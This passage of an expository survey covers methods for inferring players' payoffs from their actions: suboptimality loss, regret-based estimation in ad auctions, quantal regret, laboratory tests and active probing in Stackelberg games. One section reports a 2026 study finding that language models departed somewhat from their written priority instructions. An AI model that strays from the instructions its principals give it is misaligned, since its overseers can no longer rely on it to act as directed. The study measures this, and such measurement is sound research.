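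The *suboptimality loss* of Feik and colleagues also judges candidate payoffs by the gains that players passed up. Write θ for the unknown parameters, such as the weights on known features, and Uᵢ for player i's payoff. For N observed joint actions,

loss(θ) = (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ max over x of [Uᵢ(x, the others' actions in j; θ) − Uᵢ(the joint action in j; θ)]

where j runs over the observations, i over the players, and x over the actions that player i could have taken. The loss is zero only if every observed joint action is an equilibrium under θ.

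This is a stricter test than regret, because the best alternative may differ from one observation to the next. In the park's equilibrium, the poacher has no regret, since always hunting in one area would also earn 2.4 a day on average. But the poacher would earn 4.8 if he could choose after learning where the patrol was. If the observer enters each day's joint action into the formula, the poacher therefore has an average loss of 2.4 even under the true payoffs. The method works better for games in which players settle on definite quantities or prices than for games in which they randomise.

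If payoffs are linear in θ, the loss is convex, so a descent algorithm will not get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. Each step needs only every player's best response to the observed actions of the others, which is much easier to compute than an equilibrium. As with the equilibrium inequalities, the analyst has to fix the scale of the payoffs, for example by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1.

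Feik and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions,

(μ − L/2) · D² ≤ loss ≤ slope-based loss

D is the distance from the observed joint action to the equilibrium that θ predicts, μ measures how strongly incentives pull the players towards a single equilibrium, and L is an upper limit on how sharply each player's payoff curves. The inequality guarantees that a small loss means an accurate prediction only if μ is greater than L/2. For two firms that sell the same product at constant unit costs and face a straight-line demand curve, μ − L/2 is zero. The slope-based loss on the right of the inequality comes from an earlier family of methods, which check whether payoffs are level at the observed actions or rise only towards unavailable actions.

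The researchers compared the slope-based method with the new suboptimality loss in 50 simulated games. In each game, 20 firms chose how much to sell in up to seven markets, and their costs rose with output. Each method used 20 noisy observations to predict the equilibria under 50 new sets of demand conditions. With almost no noise, both predicted nearly perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the true quantities, errors rose sharply with the slope-based method but slowly with the suboptimality loss. At a high level of noise, more observations made predictions worse with the slope-based method and better with the suboptimality loss.

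The noise in these tests was random error around an equilibrium. Players who are still learning can be wrong in the same direction for weeks, as when an advertiser starts with low bids and gradually raises them. The simulations don't show how the loss performs in that case, and Feik and colleagues did not test it on field data.

### Short records with several players

The Payoff Inference Engine deals with situations that have left only a short record. Chen, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, in *PIE*, developed it to study conflicts between governments and armed groups, including Lashkar-e-Taiba, which carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. They assume that in each round, a player chooses the action that would have done best against what the others did in the past, with recent rounds counting more. If a player chose a in round t, then for every alternative b,

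Σ 0.9^(t−1−r) · [k · u(b, sᵣ) − u(a, sᵣ)] ≤ 0

where r runs over the earlier rounds, sᵣ is what the others did in round r, and u is the unknown payoff, between 0 and 1. The number k allows for imperfect choices. At k = 1 the player must choose the best action, and at k = 0.9 an action with 90% of the best payoff is good enough.

This assumes much more than low regret, because it specifies how the player chooses. The rule can also perform badly, since a patrol that knew a poacher followed it could predict the poacher's choice and make an arrest every day. If the poacher chooses at random, the inequalities can be badly misleading. For example, in the park's four-day record, the patrol was in the North on day 1 and the poacher went North on day 2. Under the rule, capture in the North must then be at least k times as good for the poacher as a successful hunt in the South.

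Equal payoffs satisfy these inequalities too, and a maximum-entropy rule would again select them, so Chen and colleagues try three other ways of choosing a solution.

- **Centroid:** draw many random solutions that satisfy every inequality and average them.
- **Soft constraints:** allow violations, and choose the payoffs that make their total as small as possible.
- **Support vector machine:** train a classifier to separate the actions that players chose from those they rejected, given the recent history, and use its score as the payoff. This method also tolerates violations and can fit curved payoff functions.

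They first tested these methods on simulated players with known payoffs. With three players and three actions each, the payoffs from the support vector machine had a median correlation of 0.73 with the true ones. This fell only to 0.66 when players acted at random 30% of the time. The centroid reached 0.45 at best, and with 10% random actions it was close to guessing. Soft constraints had an overall median of 0.22. The simulated records had 200 to 1,000 rounds, and the players followed the assumed rule except when they acted at random.

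The real records were much shorter, with 20 to 25 observations each for ten armed groups and the governments they faced. True payoffs were again unavailable, so the researchers measured how well the inferred payoffs ranked the actions that the players took. On a scale where 1 is the best score that could be expected, the median was 0.7 for the support vector machine, 0.6 for soft constraints and about 0 for the centroid. The maximum-entropy method of Waugh and colleagues scored 0.11, but it was not given information on the outcomes of actions, which it needs to work properly. With 252 months of data, the support vector machine scored 0.59 for Lashkar-e-Taiba and 0.80 for the Pakistani government.

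These scores are weak evidence about payoffs. The support vector machine's payoff function depends on the player's own past actions, so a government that repeats its policies out of habit will seem to value them highly. The formula as printed also appears to include the player's current action in that history, which would make that action easier to predict.

### What the observer has to know

To infer players' values from regret, an observer must know what would have happened if they had acted differently. Bing's records contained the bids, scores and minimum prices that decided each auction. Noti and Syrgkanis used an internal Microsoft system that recalculated clicks and costs for 12 multiples of each bid, from 0.1 to 5 times the original. An outsider who saw only the bids could not have calculated ΔP or ΔC. The Payoff Inference Engine does not need this information because it treats the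 payoff of every joint action as unknown.

The observer must also know what the players care about. The basic model assumes that advertisers want only profitable clicks. When Noti and Syrgkanis added a term for how visible the ad was, the median prediction error fell from 9.3% to 7.8%, and predictions improved for 68% of bidders. If some advertisers pay to be seen, a model without that term will give the wrong value for what a click is worth to them.

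Finally, a player's actions can have low regret under a wrong value as well as under the right one. Hartline describes a proposed audit for price-fixing in which a regulator checks whether a seller's prices have low swap regret. If the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs, the audit uses the cost that makes regret smallest. In a simulation, some sellers passed even though their prices were above the competitive level, because those prices would have been competitive for a seller with higher costs.

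For example, suppose that a shop can sell 12 − 2p units a day at price p, given its rivals' current prices. Its most profitable price is then 3 plus half its unit cost. With a unit cost of 2, the shop should charge 4. If it charges 5 as part of a secret agreement, its record has no regret if its unit cost is assumed to be 4, so that cost would pass the audit. A regulator who had seen the shop's invoices would know the cost was 2 and the shop was earning 6 a day when it could have earned 8.

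## Laboratory tests against known payoffs

On Bing, only the advertisers knew what a click was worth, so nobody could check the estimates. In a laboratory, the experimenters decide what each outcome pays. They can estimate the payoffs from people's actions, without using the amounts they assigned, and then compare the two.

### Four models of a sealed bid

In a first-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidding the full value of the object leaves no profit, so bidders bid less than the object is worth to them. To recover the values, an observer has to work out how far each bid is below the bidder's value.

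In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortacsu (2003) compared ways of estimating payoffs from bids. Their data came from a 1989 experiment with 18 MBA students in three groups of six. Each student took part in 28 auctions, and the researchers dropped the first four. In every auction, each student drew a value between $0 and $30, with all amounts equally likely, and the winner earned their value minus their bid. The students named one bid for a market with three bidders and another for a market with six, and a coin toss decided which size applied. Afterwards the experimenters wrote all bids and values on a blackboard.

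The standard method assumes that bidders are in equilibrium and care only about average profit. A slightly higher bid wins more often but earns less per win, and at the best bid the two effects cancel. With N bidders, this gives

v = b + G(b) / [(N − 1) · g(b)]

where v is the value behind a bid of b, G(b) is the share of bids below b, and g(b) is the density of bids around b. In this experiment, equilibrium bids are two thirds of the value with three bidders and five sixths with six.

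The students bid more than that. The paper's regressions imply that they bid about 81% of their value with three bidders and 87% with six. If values are evenly spread and everybody bids the same share of their value, the formula multiplies each bid by N/(N − 1), which is 1.5 with three bidders and 1.2 with six. The estimated values are then about 22% too high with three bidders and 4% too high with six. The actual estimates with three bidders were also too high, and included many values between $30 and $40, which no student had drawn.

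Bajari and Hortacsu tried several alternatives. One version of the equilibrium model let bidders differ from one another, and another made them risk-averse, meaning they would give up some average profit for a better chance of winning. A learning model assumed students judged their chances from the bids on the blackboard so far. The last model was quantal response equilibrium, in which bidders follow the logit rule. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions of values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

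| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, identical bidders | 0.107 | 0.039 |
| Equilibrium, differing bidders | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Equilibrium, risk-averse bidders | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Learning | 0.132 | 0.050 |
| Quantal response | 0.118 | 0.105 |

The risk-averse model came closest, but it relied on a figure from earlier experiments. The researchers set the coefficient of risk aversion to 0.5 for everyone, a typical value in those experiments, because estimating it from the bids often gave implausible results, as high as 4.24. An analyst of field data may have no such figure. The researchers preferred the model that lets bidders differ, although all the students drew their values from the same distribution. They found that modification by accident while working with these data, so it still needs a test on fresh data.

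Quantal response did badly because it mispredicted bids that almost never win. With six bidders, a bid below $10 has almost no chance, so the logit model predicts that a bidder with a low value will be nearly indifferent between all such bids and scatter them widely. Students with low values instead bid close to their value. The model estimated the lowest value at $8.44 with six bidders and the highest at $38.12 with three, even though the researchers had built in the assumption that values were evenly spread.

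Bajari and Hortacsu conclude that the models with rational bidders gave better estimates than the "behavioral" ones. The table is a lenient test, however, because a method can match the overall distribution of values and still misestimate individual bidders' values. For example, one student bid about 90% of value in the three-bidder market, and the model with differing bidders overestimated that student's values by 23%.

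### Regret in a laboratory ad auction

The regret method that Nekipelov and colleagues applied to Bing doesn't assume that players are in equilibrium. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) tested it on an ad-auction experiment. The 120 participants played in groups of five, with one auction per second for 25 minutes (1,500 auctions). Each auction sold five ad positions, with click probabilities from 2% to 38%. The members of each group had randomly assigned values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click, and could change their bids at any time.

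Half of the 24 sessions used the generalised second-price rule (GSP), which search engines commonly use. The other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), under which bidding one's true value is always best. Under each rule, participants knew their value in half of the sessions and had to work it out from their earnings in the rest.

Participants changed their bids more often as the session went on, even when they knew their value and the best strategy was to bid it. Regret fell, but not equally for everyone. In the second half of the session, participants with a value of 45 lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with a value of 21 lost more than 50%.

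Because the values were randomly assigned, differences in skill or education cannot explain this gap. Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value players were frustrated by repeatedly getting the worst positions, even though they should have been getting them, and overbid to win. Their losses in coins were less dramatic because they had little to earn. Nekipelov and colleagues had suggested that Bing advertisers with high regret were still learning. The experiment adds the possibility that some of them valued a click less than their rivals did.

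Nisan and Noti estimated each participant's value as the one with the smallest regret in the second half of the session. They measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. Under VCG, the error was 23.4% of the true value, the same as for the equilibrium method, which averages a participant's bids. Under GSP, it was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference from the 30.6% method was statistically significant.

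The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it brought little improvement. Every method did worst on participants with low values, because overbidding makes a participant's value look higher than it is. The regret method's error under VCG was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Under GSP, its estimates for participants with the lowest value averaged 137% of their true value.

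### Quantal regret

The value with the smallest regret is the best estimate only if players minimise regret almost perfectly. In their paper on *quantal regret*, Nisan and Noti assume instead that a sequence of actions is more likely the less regret it causes. If R(v) is the player's average regret per round when the true value is v, the probability of the observed sequence is proportional to exp(−λR(v)). An observer who starts with no preference among the candidate values then uses this probability as a weight for each candidate and takes the average:

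estimate = Σ v · exp(−λR(v)) / Σ exp(−λR(v))

The number λ sets how strongly players avoid regret. At λ = 0, the estimate is the middle of the candidate range, and it approaches the value with the smallest regret as λ grows. Nisan and Noti suggest setting λ to 1 divided by the smallest payoff difference players would care about, which they take to be about 3% of the average payoff.

#### A worked case

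The example is a session from an experiment that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008. One player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The first player's payoff for Up and Left, x, is hidden. The table shows the other payoffs and how often each joint action occurred over 200 rounds.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | x (7% of rounds) | 0 (4%) |
| **Down** | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

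The first player's average payoff was 0.07x + 0.61 × 9 + 0.28 × 10, or 0.07x + 8.29. The opponent played Left in 68% of rounds, so always playing Up would have earned 0.68x, and always playing Down would have earned 9.32. Regret is the larger of these two amounts minus the actual average. With λ = 3, five candidates have these weights:

| Candidate x | Regret | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.105 |
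| 7 | 0.54 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.372 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.698 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 0.012 |

The true payoff was 10. The weighted average of the five candidates is 10.7, or 10.2 if the candidates are all the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Nash equilibrium gives 13.7, and the whole number with the smallest regret is 13.

Quantal regret does better here because regret rises slowly below 13 and steeply above it. A player would have lost little by playing this way if their true payoff was 10, but a lot if it was 16. The Nash estimate uses only the opponent's frequencies, not the first player's. The first player chose Up in just 11% of rounds, which suggests that Up was the worse action.

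The estimate depends somewhat on the range of candidates, and would fall to about 9.5 if the observer also considered payoffs down to −20. The formula's weights are correct only if a certain normalising constant is the same for every candidate, an assumption that Nisan and Noti say cannot be read as a realistic model of the world. The case for the method therefore depends on how well it performs.

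#### Results in two experiments

Selten and Chmura's experiment covered 12 games with two actions per player, in 108 sessions. Each session had eight people, four in each role, who were matched at random in each of 200 rounds. Everyone saw the complete payoff table and earned money in proportion to their total payoff. Nisan and Noti hid one of the eight payoffs at a time and estimated it from the other seven and the average frequencies in the session. They also applied the method to their ad auctions, using whole sessions. The table shows root-mean-square errors, in payoff units for the games and in coins for the auctions. The percentages are the shares of estimates within 3 units of the true value for the games, or within 6 coins for the auctions.

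| Method | Two-action games | VCG auctions | GSP auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3.41 (69%) | 6.46 (62%) | 9.73 (48%) and 9.87 (42%) |
| Smallest regret | 3.25 (75%) | 6.26 (63%) | 8.02 (57%) |
| Quantal regret | 2.29 (82%) | 4.22 (82%) | 5.09 (82%) |

Guessing 33 coins for every bidder, regardless of the bids, would give an error of about 8.5 coins. Under GSP, both equilibrium methods did worse than this guess, and smallest regret did only slightly better. Quantal regret did clearly better than the guess under both rules.

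Nisan and Noti also tried the version that Nekipelov and colleagues used on Bing, which minimises regret as a share of the best attainable profit. Its error was 7.15 coins under VCG and 11.06 under GSP. Bing's advertisers are more experienced than these participants and often use software, so these figures can't be applied directly to Bing. They are still a reason to treat the individual Bing estimates with caution.

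Smallest regret sometimes has a lower error than quantal regret. In half of the two-action games, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. When the observer knows this and combines the evidence from both players, the error of smallest regret falls to 1.66, against 1.94 for quantal regret.

### Equilibria based on human behaviour

Nash equilibrium is an easy baseline to beat because people often deviate from it in experiments. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) therefore compared quantal regret with four equilibrium concepts from behavioural economics, again hiding one payoff at a time in the Selten and Chmura data.

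| Method | How players are assumed to behave | Root-mean-square error | Average error | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | Sequences with less regret are more likely | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | Respond optimally to 12 remembered moves by opponents | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | Remember six payoffs from each action and choose the action with the higher total | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
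| Impulse balance | Feel equal pulls towards both actions after seeing what they missed, with losses counting double | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| Quantal response | Follow the logit rule | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | Always respond optimally | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

All four behavioural concepts were significantly more accurate than Nash equilibrium. Their estimates were also close to the true payoffs more often than those from quantal regret, but included more large errors, which raised their root-mean-square error. On that measure, quantal regret significantly outperformed only impulse balance, so the experiment does not show which of the leading methods is best.

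The behavioural concepts also had an advantage that field analysts lack, because Noti took their settings, such as the 12 remembered moves and a logit precision of 1.05, from earlier work that had fitted them to this same experiment with the payoffs known. With that precision, inverting the logit rule in the worked case gives an estimate of 10.8, much better than the Nash estimate of 13.7. An observer who had to guess the precision could do worse. Quantal regret used the rule of thumb for λ, and choosing λ from the other 11 games instead did not change the conclusions.

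### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025) simplified the bidder's task in *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*. Each of their 704 online participants competed with a computer to sell an item that cost the participant 85 coins to supply. The lower bidder won and was paid the amount they bid. In each of 20 rounds, a chart showed either the chance of winning at each bid or the expected profit for sellers with various costs. Participants therefore didn't have to predict what another person would do.

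They still bid too low in about 80% of rounds. To see how this affects the estimates, suppose the computer is equally likely to bid any amount from 85 to 125. A seller with a cost of 85 should then bid 105, and would win half the time. If the seller bids 95 to win more often, an observer who assumes this is the best bid will infer a cost of 65.

The real estimates erred in the same direction. Assuming optimal bids gave cost estimates that were too low and widely scattered. The logit rule reduced the error, and adding risk aversion cut the mean squared error to about a tenth of its original size, although the estimated costs were still somewhat too low. Because every seller had a cost of 85, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would distinguish low-cost sellers from high-cost ones.

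Language models make it possible to repeat such tests many times. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used three models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave each model written instructions about how much weight to give its own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. Twenty-three of these instruction profiles had definite targets. Each model then played three games in which private gain can conflict with the common good. The games lasted one to five rounds, and each model had information about the rule its scripted partner followed.

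The researchers estimated the priorities from the models' choices, along with several kinds of imperfection, including inconsistent choices, short-sightedness and a habit of repeating the last action. The correlation between intended and estimated priorities was between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the game. Extreme priorities were easy to tell apart, but moderate ones were not. Profiles with an intended weight of 1/3 on earnings were estimated at 0.47 on average, and those with an intended weight of 1/2 at 0.48. Some estimates were far off. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight should have been 1, but it averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

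Such a gap can mean either that the method failed or that the model didn't follow its instructions. Abels and colleagues found that the estimated priorities predicted new choices better than the intended ones did, even when predictions from the intended priorities also allowed for imperfect choice. This suggests that the models departed somewhat from their instructions. It also means that instructions in words are a less certain standard of truth than money that an experimenter promises to pay.

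### When a more realistic model helps

Bajari and Hortacsu found that a more realistic model of choice did not give better estimates, but Noti, Kayongo and colleagues, and Abels and colleagues found that it did.

The results differ most for the logit rule combined with risk aversion. Kayongo and colleagues got their best estimates from this combination, but it fitted Bajari and Hortacsu's data extremely poorly. Bajari and Hortacsu point out that earlier researchers had used it successfully, but with the bidders' true values as an input.

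A likely explanation is that the observers had different numbers of other unknowns to estimate. Kayongo and colleagues knew the exact chance of winning at every bid, and each seller's cost was the same in all 20 rounds. In Noti's test, the observer knew the precision and seven of the eight payoffs. Bajari and Hortacsu had to estimate the precision, the chances of winning and the range of values together, from the bids of students whose values changed in every auction. A realistic model has more unknowns, which can absorb errors that would otherwise show up as a bad fit. The model can correct for human mistakes if outside information fixes those extra unknowns. Otherwise, a simple model that is slightly wrong may estimate payoffs more accurately.

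With six bidders, even the standard equilibrium method came close to the true distribution of values, because competition narrows the gap between the bid that theory predicts and the bidder's full value.

### What assigned payoffs leave out

All these tests with people treat the money the experimenter pays as the true payoff, but a participant may also enjoy winning. Some of Kayongo and colleagues' participants reported that they had recognised the best bid and deliberately bid lower to improve their chances. In the ad auctions, an estimate of 29 coins for someone with an assigned value of 21 counts as an error. If that person was willing to pay 8 extra coins for the satisfaction of a click, 29 is what a click was worth to them, and the estimate is correct. Researchers cannot tell from the bids alone whether a participant enjoyed winning or made a mistake.

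Small stakes make both more likely. In Bajari and Hortacsu's data, departing from the equilibrium bid lost students an average of only 36 cents per auction with three bidders and 5 cents with six. A firm bidding for a large contract has more reason to calculate carefully, so equilibrium methods might do better on such bids than in a laboratory.

The estimation problems were also small. In the two-action games, the seven known payoffs fixed the scale and left one number to estimate. The tests therefore do not show whether an observer could recover a whole payoff table from actions, which is theoretically impossible without further assumptions.

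The participants knew the rules, and in most of the experiments they knew their own payoffs from the start. In half of the ad-auction sessions, however, they had to deduce their value from their earnings. Under GSP, quantal regret made significantly larger errors in those sessions than in sessions where participants knew their value.

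## Experiments that vary one player's behaviour to learn another's payoffs

A record of one fixed pattern of play gives too few equations to determine a player's payoffs, however long the record is. An observer who is also a player can get more equations by changing their own behaviour and watching how the others respond. Such variation sometimes occurs without an experiment, but an experimenter can choose the most informative changes.

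### Two patrols instead of one

Suppose the poacher knows how often the patrol guards each area and follows the logit rule with a precision of 1. The patrol knows this, and also knows that capture is worth 0 to the poacher. It wants to learn the values of the northern and southern prizes, vN and vS.

If the patrol goes North on 60% of days, the poacher splits the days evenly. The log-odds are zero, so the two areas have the same expected payoff:

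0.4 vN = 0.6 vS

As before, this fixes only the ratio of the prizes, and a longer record of the same patrol would not change that. Now the patrol switches to 50%. As in the earlier example of the coin-tossing patrol, the poacher goes North on about 73% of days, which gives

0.5 (vN − vS) = 1

The first equation gives vN = 1.5 vS. Substituting this into the second gives 0.25 vS = 1, so vS = 4 and vN = 6.

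With a finite record, the accuracy of the estimate depends on which patrols the observer compares. The table gives the typical errors after 1,000 days of each patrol.

| Share of days the patrol spends in the North | Error in the northern prize | Error in the southern prize |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 40% and 80% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Patrols of 50% and 60% are so similar that small errors in the observed frequencies cause large errors in the estimated prizes. Patrols of 0% and 100% differ the most, but they make the poacher too predictable. When the patrol never guards the North, the poacher hunts in the South on only two or three days in 1,000, and log-odds calculated from so few days are unreliable. A good experiment changes the patrol a lot, but not so much that the poacher nearly always makes the same choice.

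### Fitting the past and making good decisions

Suppose the park has only the record of the 60% patrol. One analyst estimates the prizes at 3 and 2, another at 6 and 4, and a third at 12 and 8. All three estimates fit the record perfectly. Whether the differences matter depends on what the park wants to do.

If the patrol wants to catch the poacher as often as possible, all three analysts recommend guarding the North on about 55% of days. The patrol then earns about 2.56 a day, the most it can get, so the ambiguity has almost no effect on its earnings.

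Suppose the North is a breeding ground, and the park wants to limit the poacher to going there on at most 10% of days. With the true prizes of 6 and 4, the park must patrol the North on 82% of days. The analyst who believes the prizes are 12 and 8 recommends 71%, and the poacher then goes North on 25% of days. The analyst who believes they are 3 and 2 concludes that even patrolling there every day would not be enough.

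Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, judge payoff estimates by the decisions they lead to. They study repeated Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The leader uses the estimated payoffs to choose a strategy. The *Stackelberg sub-optimality* of that strategy is how much less it earns against the real follower than the best strategy would. Regret would be the wrong measure because it assumes that the follower's behaviour stays the same when the leader changes strategy.

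The chosen strategy's predicted payoff is at least as high as that of the truly best strategy, so the real loss cannot exceed the sum of the errors in these two predictions. Errors in predicting the follower's response to any other strategy do not add to this limit. In the park, the best patrol for catching the poacher is close to the recorded 60%, so all three estimates predict the response well. The patrol that protects the breeding ground is much further from 60%.

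### Why a longer record may not help

Bergerault and colleagues prove that data from one fixed pair of strategies cannot always guarantee a small loss, however large the sample. Their proof compares two followers who produce identical data.

The leader chooses A or B, and earns 1 whenever the follower chooses X instead of Y. One follower's preference for X increases as the leader plays A more often, while the other's increases as the leader plays B more often. At the leader's current strategy, both followers are indifferent between X and Y and choose X half the time.

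Suppose the current strategy is an even split and the precision is 1. With the payoffs in the proof, a leader who always plays A gets X in 62% of rounds from the follower who likes A, but in 38% from the one who likes B. Always playing B reverses these percentages. Any change that helps against one follower hurts equally against the other, so the safest choice is to keep the even split. This still falls 12 percentage points short of the best strategy against either follower, and more data cannot reduce the gap because both followers choose each action with the same probability under the even split.

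The general proof covers every possible current strategy. At a precision of 1, any method has at least a 50% chance of losing more than 0.077 per round against one of the two followers.

Outside knowledge can sometimes rule out this worst case. In the park example, an observer who assumes that the prizes are positive can rule out the possibility that the poacher hopes to be caught, but still doesn't know how large the prizes are.

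### Choosing the most informative strategy

Like Liao and colleagues, Bergerault and colleagues assume that players follow a logit rule with a known precision and that payoffs are a weighted sum of d known features. Their algorithm estimates the weights.

1. In a warm-up phase, the leader plays a preset selection of actions that together provide information on every weight the follower's choices can reveal.
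2. The algorithm finds the weights that make the observed responses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.
3. It calculates the *Fisher information* of each strategy the leader could play next, which measures how much one response would narrow down the weights. It picks the strategy that adds the most information where the existing data are weakest.
4. The leader plays this strategy, records the follower's action, and returns to step 2.

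Suppose the park's patrol has a long record at 60%, and the current estimates of the prizes are 6 and 4. The record gives a good estimate of their ratio but not of their size. The third step would choose a patrol of either 36% or 84%. The poacher goes North on 92% of days at 36% and on 8% of days at 84%. Both patrols are therefore very different from the one on record, but neither makes the poacher's choice certain.

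After the warm-up and K further rounds, the leader's loss is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The researchers also prove that no method can improve on the 1/√K factor in the worst case. Their worst-case example is a game in which one of the leader's d actions makes the follower slightly more willing to do what the leader wants, and the leader has to find out which one.

### Simulations

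Active selection should help most when few of the leader's actions are informative. Bergerault and colleagues built a game with only one informative action. When the leader takes it, one of the follower's two options gives the follower a payoff 1 higher than the other, but the two payoffs are equal when the leader does anything else.

The leader earns 1 if it takes the informative action and the follower chooses the better option, and a guaranteed 0.75 from every other action. The follower's true gain is 1, so with a precision of 2, a follower who expects the informative action chooses the better option 88% of the time. The leader should therefore always take the informative action. It will do so if it estimates the follower's gain to be above about 0.55, so even a poor estimate can lead to the right decision.

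In 100 repetitions, the algorithm found the informative action quickly. A leader who kept one random strategy and a leader who drew a new random strategy every round both learned much more slowly, and they fell further behind as the number of uninformative actions grew.

The researchers also simulated patrols in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a game built from recorded elephant movements. The leader chose among 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and the poacher chose among 23 locations. Full patrol coverage removed two thirds of a location's value to the poacher. The methods estimated three weights from up to 1,600 poacher actions, and the researchers repeated the simulation 50 times.

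Some of the rival methods learned from a fixed patrol that was already optimal or in equilibrium, an advantage they would not have in a real park. The active method did about as well as the best of these for the patrol's original goal. It had a clearer advantage when the researchers used the same estimates to plan patrols for ten new goals, which prioritised the locations differently. They picked these goals from 500 random ones to be as varied as possible, which probably favoured a method that explores widely.

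The simulation suggests that active selection learns useful payoffs faster, but it does not test the impossibility proof. With 23 locations, a single fixed patrol gives 22 equations for three weights, so a long enough record of it would normally be enough to estimate them.

The simulations also worked with far less data than the theory requires. The required warm-up grows exponentially with the product of the precision and the size of the weights. For the Lobéké game, the formula in the proof gives about 15 million rounds at 95% confidence. The simulations used 50 warm-up rounds or none, with little difference in the results.

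### Equilibria that exist only in the estimated game

When players choose at the same time, an analyst usually looks for an equilibrium of the estimated game. Freihaut and Ramponi, in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly this can turn out in a game where two players each choose A or B and do best when their choices match. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

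| Joint action | True payoffs | Estimated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First chooses A, second chooses B | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| First chooses B, second chooses A | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both choose B | 2, 3 | −2, −2 |

The observer always sees both players choose A. The estimated payoffs explain this because neither player would gain by switching. But the observations give no evidence about either player's payoffs when the other chooses B, and the estimates for those cases are wrong. In the estimated game, both outcomes where the players choose different actions are also equilibria. Real players who followed an analyst's advice to choose different actions would get nothing, although either could gain 2 or 3 by switching.

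In the full version of the example, players whose first choices match get 1 in every later round and those whose first choices don't match get 0, so the loss grows with the length of the game.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider several ways to prevent this. The observer could require the estimated payoffs to explain every equilibrium of the true game, but will rarely see more than one. Observing players in a quantal response equilibrium helps, because every action then appears in a long enough record. In simulations of the matching game, payoffs estimated from such play created no new equilibria in fixed actions and correlated more closely with the true payoffs.

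The guarantee for this case assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability. Halving this minimum multiplies the required number of observations by 16. Even with that many observations, the record determines only each action's average payoff against the observed opponent.

Freihaut and Ramponi need records from two suitably different games to recover individual payoffs. They also assume that each payoff is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the player's own action and one that depends on the opponent's. The same assumption gave a wrong answer in the park. The two-patrol experiment works without it because the observer already knows what capture is worth.

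### The cost of probing

An informative strategy often earns a low payoff. The best patrol for catching the poacher earns about 2.56 a day, while a patrol of 36% earns 1.92 and one of 84% earns 1.08. The last two are equally informative about the size of the prizes, so 36% is the better choice of the two.

A patrol of 50% is better still. It takes 2.2 days to provide as much information as one day at 36%, but it loses only 0.14 in earnings over those days, compared with 0.64 for the day at 36%. Patrolling at 36% also harms wildlife, because the poacher hunts undisturbed in the North on 59% of days, about twice as often as under the best patrol.

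The algorithm of Bergerault and colleagues counts only the loss after learning has finished, so it ignores these costs. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, offer one method that is designed only to gain information and another that balances information against the leader's own costs. For players with quadratic cost functions, they prove that the second method approaches the leader's best strategy as the rounds accumulate, though they do not establish how many rounds are enough. In their simulations, the second method got there faster than a method that did not explore.

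### Followers who conceal their payoffs

A follower who notices the experiment may try to influence its result. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses followers who consistently behave as if they had another type's payoffs, so that the leader learns the wrong ones. According to *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), a follower can always compute in polynomial time the false payoffs that give it the best outcome.

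For example, suppose the poacher is perfectly rational and, when indifferent, does what the patrol prefers, as these models usually assume. If the patrol knows the true prizes, it guards the North on 60% of days. The poacher still hunts there and earns 2.4 a day, while the patrol earns 3. Now suppose the poacher behaves throughout as if both prizes were equal. The patrol's best strategy is then to split its days evenly. The poacher can hunt in the North every day without revealing the pretence, and earns 3 a day, while the patrol earns only 2.5.

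The patrol cannot detect this from the actions alone, because the false payoffs fit them perfectly. But a poacher earns less by deceiving the patrol while it is experimenting. If the patrol tries 55%, a poacher who pretends that the prizes are equal has to hunt in the South and earn 2.2, instead of 2.7 in the North. Somebody who expects to hunt for only a few days has little reason to accept this loss. If there were many independent poachers, each would bear the loss from misleading the patrol, while all the others shared the benefit.

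### Errors in the response model

Honest followers can also mislead the leader if they do not respond as the model assumes. Suppose the patrol moves from 60% to 50%, but the poacher doesn't notice and keeps splitting the days evenly. The observer concludes that the prizes are equal. But the earlier record gave a ratio of 1.5, and the prizes can fit both results only if they are both zero. The observer should leave out the days before the poacher has had time to adjust, but may not know how many there are.

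A wrong precision does less harm, because it changes the scale of the estimated prizes but the predicted responses to every patrol are still correct. The error matters for decisions that require comparing the prizes with something else, such as a wage that might persuade the poacher to stop hunting.

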